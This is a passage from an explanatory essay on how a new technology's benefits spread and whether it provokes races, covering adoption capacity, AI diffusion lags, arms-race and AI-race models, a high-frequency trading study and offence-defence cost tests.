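Organisations can fail to get the full benefit of a technology too. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a state's gains from a new way of fighting depend on whether it has the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Under this theory, which he calls adoption-capacity theory, expensive innovations favour rich states, while those that require reorganisation favour flexible ones. An innovation that requires little money or reorganisation should spread quickly, leaving its inventor with only a short advantage.

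Horowitz later applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He judges the financial barrier by what each unit of hardware costs and whether the underlying technology is commercial, since rivals find purely military technology harder to copy. The organisational barrier depends on whether the innovation would disrupt what a force sees as its main job or threaten the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Leading forces often struggle to make such changes because it is hard to argue for upheaval in an organisation that believes it is already ahead.

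The aircraft carrier is a useful test because the country with the head start did not gain the most. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best at using battleships and at first saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies instead used the carrier as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare.

An assessor in 1918 who expected the inventor to benefit most would have been wrong. Asking which navy would have to change its habits most would have given the assessor a better chance of predicting the outcome, because Britain was the most attached to the battleship. But the assessor would first have had to imagine the mobile airfield. A force's ability to adopt a technology depends on what the technology is used for, and the most important use may not be the one its inventor has in mind.

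One case can't prove the theory, particularly one its author chose knowing the outcome. Geography could also explain the outcome. A war across the Pacific would be fought far from most airfields on land, so the United States and Japan had a strong reason to want aircraft carriers. The case is stronger evidence that inventing a technology doesn't guarantee benefiting from it than that flexibility determined who benefited.

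Flexibility is also difficult to measure. When Horowitz studied which terrorist groups took up suicide bombing, he measured flexibility by a group's age, reasoning that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, replied that size would be a better measure. A large, young group would count as flexible by age but rigid by size.

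Given this disagreement, it is safer to ask what specific changes the technology requires, such as who would lose rank or work, what staff would have to learn, and whether two departments that dislike each other would have to share their data. The answers can show whether an actor is likely to get most of the benefit or very little of it, but they won't give a precise figure.

### How long the advantage lasts

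An advantage over a rival shrinks when the rival gets the same technology, or something close enough to it. For AI, much of the timing depends on cost. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how the cost of training an AI model falls and who benefits. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets by spending *i* dollars on computing as:

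*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The inner function, *f*ₕ, converts dollars into computing operations, and it improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function, *f*ₐ, converts those operations into performance, and it improves as researchers find better training methods. Progress in either one has two effects at the same time:

- **The access effect:** a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a model to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021, it cost $5.
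- **The performance effect:** a given amount of money buys better performance. A company that still spent $1,000 in 2021 could expect a better model than it got in 2017.

Suppose a large AI company, a mid-sized firm and a hobbyist each spend a fixed amount, and some new ability appears once a model is good enough. The large company reaches that point first, followed by the mid-sized firm and eventually the hobbyist as costs fall. By then, the large company has moved on to something better, so it is still ahead even though everyone now has the original ability.

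The value of that remaining lead depends on whether better performance still makes a difference. Pilz and colleagues call the point beyond which further improvement makes almost no difference the performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the newest one gives its owner hardly any edge and followers can catch up. A tiny lead can be worth a lot where the best performer takes the prize. For example, a stock trader whose program is slightly faster than everyone else's can exploit price differences before they disappear. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical lead if switching to a competitor is inconvenient.

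The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, but the leaders have greatly increased theirs over time. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Growth like this widens the gap between the leaders and everyone else.

The basic model also assumes that actors can use only the AI they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax this assumption because it leaves out everyone who gains only by copying. A developer may publish a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, or a spy may steal them. A group that could never raise $100 million can then run the model for the price of the hardware, and the developer cannot take it back. An assessor who considers only the actors who could build the technology will count too few beneficiaries and overestimate the first user's lead.

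### The lag behind closed models

Open-weight AI models are models whose parameters anyone can download. How long they take to match closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, gives a rough idea of how soon copiers will have an ability that is new today.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. Its researchers score models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than it. The lag grew to six months when they required the open-weight model to score strictly higher. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate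 put the average lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The real lag between open-weight and closed models may be longer than the measured one. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. Companies also do not always release their best closed models, so the best public model can be behind the best one that exists.

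A US government evaluation illustrates the problem with public tests. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. The developer's own results put the model about two months behind the leading American models, but CAISI (2026), whose tests included private ones, found a lag of about eight months.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, shows a similar pattern, with open models lagging by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. An AI model made many of the decisions about which data to include, although the human authors overruled some. They say the private figure might be too high because testers, to keep their questions secret, often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower the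 scores.

For a general-purpose model, then, a lag of four to ten months is a better estimate than any single number. The lag also varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities. People with modest hardware may have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year.

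These estimates don't give the diffusion lag for any particular actor. If the developer sells access to anyone with a credit card, a rival can start using the model on launch day. The open-weight lag matters most for actors whom the developer refuses to serve and for those who want a copy without the developer's safeguards. After they get the model, they still need time to learn to use it.

### An example with three states

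The satellite-photograph model from the start of this section can show how these estimates fit together, using invented figures. Three neighbouring states watch the same border, and each wants to detect as many military vehicle movements as possible within a day. The large state now detects 60 percent of them, the medium state 50 percent and the small state 30 percent. In trials, fully trained analysts with enough photographs detect 80 percent using the model, whichever state they come from.

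The states differ in how much of that improvement they can achieve in practice. The large state gets only 60 percent of it because its army and air force keep separate archives and won't merge them. The medium state has a single small intelligence unit and gets 70 percent. The small state can afford few photographs and gets 20 percent.

The developer is based in the large state and at first sells only to that state's government. The medium state waits eight months for an open-weight model that is just as good. The small state waits ten months, because it needs a version that runs on cheaper computers.

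| State | Uplift in trials (percentage points) | Share it can use | Usable gain (percentage points) | Months of use in the first year | Usable gain × months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 60% | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Medium | 30 | 70% | 21 | 4 | 84 |
| Small | 50 | 20% | 10 | 2 | 20 |

If the assessor considers only the trials, the small state gains the most and the large state the least. If the assessor also accounts for each state's ability to use the model, the medium state gains the most and the small state the least. Adding the lag reverses the original ranking, so that over the year the large state gains the most and the small state the least.

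The yearly total does not show how the large state's lead changes during the year. Before the release, its detection rate is 10 points higher than the medium state's. For the first eight months afterwards, the lead is 22 points, because the large state detects 72 percent of movements and the medium state still detects 50 percent. The medium state then gets its own copy and reaches 71 percent, which cuts the lead to one point. The large state gains more over the year but ends it with almost none of its original lead. An assessor should therefore report the gap at several dates as well as the total.

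The ranking also depends on the lag. If the medium state waited four months instead of eight, its total would be 168 and it would overtake the large state. The order changes at a lag of about five months, between Epoch's estimate and CAISI's. The performance effect could reverse the order again. After four months, the developer might give the large state a better model, with which fully trained analysts detect 90 percent of movements. The large state's usable gain would then rise to 18 points for the rest of the year, and its total would reach 192.

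The shares in the third column are the least reliable estimates. Researchers can measure uplift in a trial and estimate the lag from past releases, but an assessor usually has to judge how much of the benefit an organisation will manage to use. Without the better model, and with a four-month lag, the medium state ranks above the large one if it can use 70 percent of the uplift, but only ties with it at 60 percent. Few assessors could distinguish 60 from 70 percent in advance. It is better to enter a range for each estimate, find out which ones change the ranking, and spend the remaining time and money on measuring those.

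## Testing whether rivals will be driven to race

A gain in power produces a race only if rivals respond with more effort. In the invented example of the three states, the satellite-photograph model put the large state well ahead of the medium state for eight months. The medium state might rush to build its own model, or it might do nothing because the two countries are allies. The second rule of humane technology, that power starts a race, predicts a race in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an assessor needs to know how strongly each side reacts to the other, what it would sacrifice to keep up, and what it would lose by staying behind.

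### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, devised the classic model of an arms race. Two sides have levels of arms *x* and *y*, which change over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The coefficients *k* and *l* are each side's reactivity, or how strongly it increases its effort when its rival does. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes them as mutual fear, and *a* and *b* as internal brakes, such as the burden on the economy. The constants *g* and *h* cover the reasons each side would have to arm even if its rival had no weapons, such as an old grievance.

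The two sides settle at a steady level only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning the brakes outweigh the reactions. Suppose the sides are identical, with *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 1. If neither reacts to the other, each settles at a level of 1. They are then like the two bakeries that bought bigger ovens because the town was growing. If both have a reactivity of 0.5, each side adds half a unit in response to the other's first unit, a quarter in response to that half, and so on, and each settles at 2.

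At a reactivity of 0.9, the additions shrink much more slowly and each side settles at 10, with nine tenths of its arms held only because of the other side. At exactly 1, the reactions never shrink, and above 1 each is larger than the one before, so in both cases the sides never settle. Real countries can't arm forever. They run out of money, fight or make a deal, and the equations don't show which.

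Two rivals can still settle when one of them reacts strongly to the other. If *a* and *b* are both 1, *k* is 2 and *l* is 0.4, then *kl* is 0.8, which is less than *ab*, and the sides settle at 15 and 7. A new technology can also start a runaway race without making either side more hostile. Suppose both sides have a reactivity of 0.9, and a cheaper kind of weapon cuts the burden of arming by a fifth, so that *a* and *b* fall from 1 to 0.8. Then *ab* falls to 0.64, which is less than the *kl* of 0.81, and two sides that would have settled at 10 no longer settle.

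But reactivity is hard to estimate. Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that Richardson did not specify what his arms race equations referred to, so nobody can estimate or test them without adding an interpretation. In AI, *x* could be spending, computing power or the number of researchers, and each choice could give a different answer. Two countries' budgets may also rise together because both economies are growing, which can be mistaken for a reaction. And before a release, there are no data on how rivals react to the new technology.

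Even good data may come too late. The table shows the level each side reaches after a given number of years if both start from zero and the other values are as before.

| Reactivity of both sides | Level after 3 years | Level after 20 years | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 3.5 | 63.9 | None |

After three years, an assessor with rough spending figures could easily confuse a reactivity of 0.9 with one of 1.1, though only 0.9 leads to a steady level. Assessors can more realistically use the equations to ask which coefficient a technology would change, and in which direction, than to forecast a level of arms.

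### When speed costs safety

In Richardson's model, the sides choose only how much to arm. Competitors who want to be first with a new technology can also save time by skipping precautions, as the Osprey programme did with its aerodynamic tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams that want to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level.

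Suppose team A has a capability of 0.6 and chooses a safety of 0.8, while team B has a capability of 0.5 and chooses a safety of 0.4. A scores −0.2 and B scores 0.1, so B wins although it is less capable. The chance of disaster is 60 percent, when it would have been 20 percent if A had won.

If A knows this, it can cut its own safety to just under 0.5 and win after all. B can then cut further, and so can A. How far they go depends on their enmity, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When both capabilities are public, the teams stop cutting once the leader's safety falls to the gap in capability divided by the enmity.

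Here the gap is 0.1. With an enmity of 0.5, A ends up with a safety of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. B could still win by cutting its safety to 0.1, but it would then have only a 10 percent chance of a success worth 1. If B lets A win, it has a 20 percent chance of a success worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.1 for B, so it has no reason to cut further. If the gap had been 0.4, A could have kept a safety of 0.8.

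Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities that can range from 0 to 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is low, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams know both capabilities, even a very strong leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind.

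Reducing enmity lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. In the public case, halving the enmity in this example lowers the risk from 42 to 23 percent. Adding competitors usually raises the risk. When teams know nothing about capabilities, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60 percent. These percentages are not estimates for real AI, because nobody has measured capability or safety on such a scale.

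### How decisive a small lead is

The finding about knowledge relies on the assumption that the highest score wins for certain, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a chance of winning that rises with the lead. For two states, their formula amounts to:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m* × lead))

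Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead raises the chance of winning the whole prize. If *m* is 0, each side wins half the time. B's score was 0.3 higher than A's in the round above, so B wins 57 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 95 percent if *m* is 10. Armstrong and colleagues had in effect made *m* infinite.

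Higher decisiveness generally makes a race more dangerous because a state gains more from each precaution it skips. Decisiveness also determines whether states should want to know how far their rivals have got, since that knowledge can make them either more careful or less. If they learn that they are far apart, both can be careful because the state behind has little chance of overtaking the one ahead. If they learn that they are close, both cut corners.

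The danger from close races outweighs the benefit of public knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In one example by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, the race is safer if each state knows the other's capability than if it knows only its own, until *m* passes 6 and public knowledge becomes more dangerous. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning.

Their historical examples are suggestive, but they don't test the model cleanly. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly instead of giving up. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private information. They treat the Soviet satellite Sputnik,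 also launched in October 1957, as a case of public information, because the United States could see that its rival was close. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. But a modified Soviet missile carried Sputnik into orbit, so the two cases are hard to separate.

The missile case also shows that fear of falling behind does not always fully explain a race. The United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead, yet it had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so something other than a Soviet lead was driving much of the buildup.

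Decisiveness is no easier to measure than reactivity. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how confident researchers are that they know what it takes to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb, and spending rose sharply. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, so greater enmity could also explain the change.

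The earlier model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a Soviet biological weapons laboratory caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk without winning any race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, the race becomes more dangerous, partly because each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. Their model still has only two states, each of which chooses once and gives up speed in exact proportion to the safety it adds, so an assessor should be careful about applying it to a long race with many companies.

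### When a safety advance raises the total risk

In a race that lasts for years, each side can also wait until it understands the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studies a race between two states that learn as they go. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is the most likely to win and the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

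Making that version safer lowers the risk of each deployment, but it can also lead states to deploy it when they would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues give an example with a leader, a laggard one step behind and a fairly low enmity of 0.3. The table shows what each state does at different levels of risk.

| Chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up |
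|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Deploy the weaker version |
| About 17% to 20% | Deploys the weaker version | Waits | Deploy the most powerful version |
| Below about 17% | Deploys the most powerful version | Deploys the most powerful version | Deploy the most powerful version |

Suppose engineers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 22 to 16 percent. Neither state would have deployed it before, but now both do, so the total risk rises. If the engineers then reduce the risk from 16 to 5 percent, the total falls, because both states were already deploying that version.

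The advance therefore does harm when it is large enough to end restraint but too small to make up for the extra use. Stafford and colleagues give autonomous weapons as a possible example. Armed forces have held back from fielding fully autonomous robots for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement might convince them that the robots are safe enough to use. Such harm is less likely between bitter enemies, who tend to deploy dangerous versions anyway.

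The thresholds of 17 and 20 percent come from values the researchers chose, so an assessor can't apply them to a real weapon. The general result holds only if states are holding back because of the danger and notice when it falls. Where several outcomes are stable, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, so rivals who fail to coordinate could end up in a more dangerous one.

They also reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model a public race is most dangerous when the two leading teams are level. They find that a state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, if enmity is high and its cruder technology has a fair chance of working. Such a state knows it may lose if it waits, so it gambles on a version it barely understands. A state that has caught up can get the same performance more safely. A state that is too far behind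 to win by gambling usually doesn't try.

The difference arises because the later model assumes that states can make the technology safer by waiting, and that the laggard's deployment can succeed however far ahead its rival is. An assessor should therefore find out whether the laggard already has something it could deploy before deciding whether a gap is reassuring.

### The trading race on the London Stock Exchange

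These models are not based on measurements, but economists have measured one commercial race in detail. When the price of a share jumps on one exchange, some offers on other exchanges are briefly out of date. Fast traders try to buy or sell at the old price before the people who made those offers can cancel them. An exchange handles requests one at a time, so a trader whose request arrives a millionth of a second late gets nothing.

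Ordinary market records show completed trades and successful cancellations, but not the failed attempts of traders who were too slow. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to failed attempts. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages on 350 large British companies, from 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

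They counted an episode as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- They were all trying to take the offer, or some were trying to take it while others tried to cancel it.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- Their messages arrived so close together that the second participant could not have been reacting to the first. The limit varied with the exchange's processing time but never exceeded half a thousandth of a second.

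The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average margin was 79 millionths. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for a typical FTSE 100 share, but about 22 percent of trading by value happened during them. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's and overtook it inside the exchange's computers.

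The average prize was about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes added up to about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The global figure is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange and could be anywhere from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. Other investors pay for these prizes through slightly worse prices, and the researchers calculate that ending the races would cut this trading cost by 17 percent.

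The sums measure what traders compete for, not what they spend on microwave links, undersea cables and computers placed next to the exchange, which is where the technology race lies. Over about a decade, traders went from measuring the contest in thousandths of a second to measuring it in millionths and even billionths. The message data don't show how much any firm spent because its rivals did, but they do show why a firm that stopped spending would lose, since six firms won 82 percent of the races.

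A tiny lead is so valuable because of the exchange's rules as well as fast computers. If an exchange collected orders for a short interval and processed them together, a trader would gain nothing by being a millionth of a second faster. An assessor should therefore check how much of the value of a small lead comes from the technology and how much from the rules under which people will use it.

### Five questions about a race

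An assessor who can't estimate reactivity directly can answer five questions to estimate it indirectly. The answers should be about a particular rival, because a technology may put pressure on one competitor but not another.

1. **Is the payoff relative?** Imagine that the first user gains and the rival stays exactly as it was. If the rival is worse off, the payoff is relative. The village next to the one with the water filter loses nothing, but a state whose neighbour can suddenly find more of its vehicles does.
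2. **Is a small lead decisive?** Ask what second place is worth. A trader who comes second gets nothing, while a state that detects 71 percent of vehicle movements is hardly worse off than one that detects 72 percent.
3. **Can rivals see the advance?** A public launch makes it obvious. If rivals can't see it, the assessor should ask what they are likely to believe, because the United States reacted to Soviet missiles that mostly didn't exist. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.
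4. **Can they copy it?** A rival that could never catch up may drop out, and one that can copy the technology overnight has little to race for. The pressure is greatest when catching up is possible but takes effort. A rival that can't copy the technology may still gamble on a cruder version.
5. **Does lagging cost them?** Even when the payoff is relative, the loss may be small or slow to arrive. The assessor should compare it with what the rival would have to spend, and which precautions it would have to drop, to keep up. A company whose customers have signed five-year contracts can afford to wait.

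If the payoff isn't relative, or lagging would barely hurt a rival, a race is unlikely whatever the other answers are, so the answers can't simply be added up into a score. If the payoff is relative and lagging would hurt, the assessor can use the other answers to help estimate how intense the race will be and when it will start. The assessor can then check the result by asking whether the rival would slow down if the first user did.

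### A nuclear programme that started no race

South Africa's nuclear weapons gave it a great deal of power but did not start a race. It ran a secret programme from 1971, stored its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, when it began to dismantle them. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, but Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the country's rivals did not race because they didn't know how far behind they were.

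Secrecy is probably only part of the explanation. Using the five questions to compare this case with the trading race and the invented border example suggests other reasons.

| Question | Faster trading | South Africa's weapons | The border model, for the medium state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the payoff relative? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the states are allies |
| Is a small lead decisive? | Yes, under the exchange's rules | No, against the superpowers | Probably not |
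| Can rivals see the advance? | Yes, they lose trades | They only suspected it | Yes, if the developer announces the sale |
| Can they copy it? | Yes, at a high price | Most neighbours could not | Yes, after eight months |
| Does lagging cost them? | Yes, at once | Little, while the weapons stayed in storage | Yes, for eight months |

South Africa's secret nuclear weapons didn't start a race, but we can't tell from this case how much the secrecy mattered by itself. Most of the country's neighbours had little prospect of building a bomb even if they had known about South Africa's, and the superpowers already had thousands. The case does show that a weapon's power alone isn't enough to cause a race, since the same kind of weapon had led to an enormous one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

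A developer usually can't rely on secrecy in the same way, because a release shows rivals what is possible. Restraint can also have more public causes. Argentina and Brazil were technically able to build nuclear weapons but chose not to risk a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute such choices partly to the large, well-known gap between these states and the nuclear powers, and partly to a treaty that offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. Based on the table, the medium state in the border example should face a short period of pressure that eases once it has its own copy.

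### Whether states are racing towards advanced AI

The same questions apply to the United States and China, which many analysts describe as racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five expert essays on this rivalry, collected by the research organisation RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. The essays are mostly about how dangerous a race would be and how to manage it. The editors did not ask the contributors to use a single definition of a race, and note that other writers have counted five separate races between the two countries.

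There is good evidence that both governments see the payoff as relative. In 2022, as Stafford and colleagues describe, the United States subsidised chip factories at home, barred the subsidised companies from building the most advanced factories in China, and tightened its limits on chip exports. China was investing heavily in its own chips. Export limits cost American companies sales, so they make little sense for a government that cares only about its own progress. The limits are weaker evidence of a race, because a government can try to hold back a rival without speeding up its own work.

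The experts disagree most about whether a lead in AI would be decisive. James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, because the rival could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks. He adds that nobody could test such an attack in advance. If he is right, even a large lead in AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power, and coming second would be bearable. Raskin's argument about a runaway lead supports the opposite conclusion.

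Leaders may race even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, regardless of what it can do. A government that wrongly expected a rival to gain the power to disarm it might attack first. In 2017, Vladimir Putin at least publicly expressed a belief in a decisive lead when he said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

Experts also disagree about whether it is safer for rivals to see each other's progress. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads competitors to neglect safety and security. Models give each view some support. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness helps when decisiveness is low, but can make matters worse when enmity is high and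 the prize is highly decisive. The case for openness therefore depends partly on whether Fearon or Raskin is right about how much a lead is worth.

None of this shows how strongly either government reacts to the other. Scharre's defence spending figures don't settle this, because a race could take place in chips and private laboratories. Better evidence would be one government changing a decision because of the other, such as raising a budget or dropping a safety rule after its rival's announcement. Brundage says that competition is already making AI developers cut corners, but his evidence comes from the commercial sector, so it is more direct evidence of a race between companies than of one between states.

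## Working out whether attackers or defenders gain more

Two island states become harder to invade if both get better sea mines, but if both get better landing craft, they become easier to invade and have more reason to fear each other. Robert Jervis, who described the security dilemma, argued that states feel more threatened and more inclined to strike first when attacking is easier. So after estimating how strongly rivals will react, an assessor still has to work out the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending.

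### Definitions that disagree

Scholars mostly accept that rough definition but measure "ease" in different ways. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) discusses several measures, the most common of which is a ratio of costs. Sean Lynn-Jones, for example, compares what an attacker must spend to win with what the defender has spent. If it takes $3 million to defeat a state that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3 to 1. Stephen Van Evera instead suggests asking how likely a determined aggressor would be to conquer a target with roughly equal resources.

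Other definitions concern the damage attackers do, how far they can coerce others by threatening an attack, or how much trouble defenders must go to. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, shows that cyberattacks look different on each measure:

- **Cost:** Some people conclude that attackers have the advantage because defenders spend more. But attacks can be expensive too, and estimates of what they cost vary by a factor of a million.
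- **Damage:** The financial losses have been large, but many analysts think the military effects have been small and reversible. Russia relied mostly on conventional weapons when it invaded Ukraine.
- **Coercion:** A small country may be able to threaten the many digital targets of a more advanced one, even if it never attacks them.
- **Trouble:** Defenders have to remember thirty passwords and work on computers cut off from the internet, which suggests that attackers have more of an advantage than anyone would like.

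Suppose a $10 gadget can cut off a house's electricity for one minute, and protection costs $200. The cost ratio favours the attacker by 20 to 1, but the damage is so small that hardly anyone would bother to attack or to buy the protection.

No single measure of the balance between attack and defence suits every purpose. Garfinkel and Dafoe define the balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so the claim that "drones favour the attacker" is too vague to assess. For anticipating races, the most useful measure is the one closest to what would make a rival respond.

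### Nitze's test for missile defence

The best-known cost test comes from the argument over President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for defences that he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete. His arms control adviser Paul Nitze set out conditions for such defences in a speech in Philadelphia, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* dates to 20 February 1985. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010), he required them to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". Time magazine reported that he wanted them to be survivable because vulnerable defences would themselves be tempting targets.

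Extra defence is cost-effective at the margin if it costs less than the extra offence needed to overcome it. If it costs more, a rival can cancel each improvement for less than the defender spent, and both sides keep spending. If it costs less, the rival has to spend more than the defender to keep up, so it has less reason to try. Comparing these costs therefore helps to predict a race as well as to judge a weapon.

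An assessor can apply the test by calculating the cost-exchange ratio, or what the defender must spend to cancel one more unit of the attacker's spending. The defence passes if the ratio is below 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warhead costs 5 and an interceptor costs 4 and hits half the time. The interceptor is cheaper, so the defence seems to pass. But if the defender fires *n* interceptors at a warhead, the chance that at least one hits is:

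1 − 0.5ⁿ

One interceptor gives a 50 percent chance of interception, two give 75 percent, and four give just under 94 percent. A defender who wants at least 95 percent needs five, which cost 20. The attacker spends 5, so the cost ratio is 4 to 1 against the defender.

The answer depends heavily on the details:

| Change to the example | Interceptors per warhead | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
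| None | 5 | 4 to 1 |
| Each interceptor hits 80 percent of the time | 2 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Each interceptor hits 95 percent of the time | 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| The defender accepts a 50 percent chance of a hit | 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| The defender can see whether each shot hit before firing the next | 1.9 on average, up to 5 | About 1.6 to 1 |

The fourth row uses the same interceptor as the first, but it passes the test because the defender needs less from it. A 50 percent chance might be good enough to protect a field of missile silos, since only some of them need to survive, but it would be a poor way to protect a city.

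Decoys can make the ratio much worse for the defender. If the attacker can add a balloon for 0.5 that the defender can't distinguish from a warhead, the defender must spend 20 to deal with it, a ratio of 40 to 1. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. If a radar fault makes all the interceptors miss together one time in ten, firing more of them can't raise the chance of a hit to 95 percent.

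A defence that fails the test can still be worth buying. A defender ten times as rich as its rival can afford to spend more than the rival on every exchange, and a city is worth far more than the interceptors that protect it. But the rival can cheaply restore its ability to attack, so failing the test is still a warning sign of a race.

### What happens when both sides spend more

The cost-exchange ratio can also change as arsenals grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple formula for an attack by *A* missiles on a target protected by *D* interceptors, each of which hits with probability *P*. If every missile that gets past the interceptors hits the target, the expected number of hits is:

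*A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

With the invented figures above, about three of 100 warheads get past 500 interceptors. If both sides double their forces, there are still five interceptors for each warhead, but about six warheads get through. To bring that number back down to three, the defender needs six interceptors for each of the 200 warheads, or 1,200 in all. The extra 700 interceptors cost 2,800, while the extra 100 warheads cost only 500. The cost ratio for this increase is therefore 5.6 to 1, worse for the defender than the original 4 to 1. Lynn-Jones's definition does not account for this change, because it treats the ratio as the same at every level of spending.

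In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of ground invasions, more spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a border has ten places where an army could cross, and only one division can usefully fight at each. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops at as few places as possible and, at each one, loses twice as many troops as the defender has there.

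If each side has two divisions, the defender has 0.2 of a division at every crossing. The attacker sends a full division to each of two crossings, loses 0.4 of a division at each, and gets 1.2 divisions through. The table gives the results for larger and smaller armies.

| Defending divisions | Divisions that get through if the attacker has an equal force | Attacking divisions needed per defending division to get one through |
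|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0 | No number is enough |

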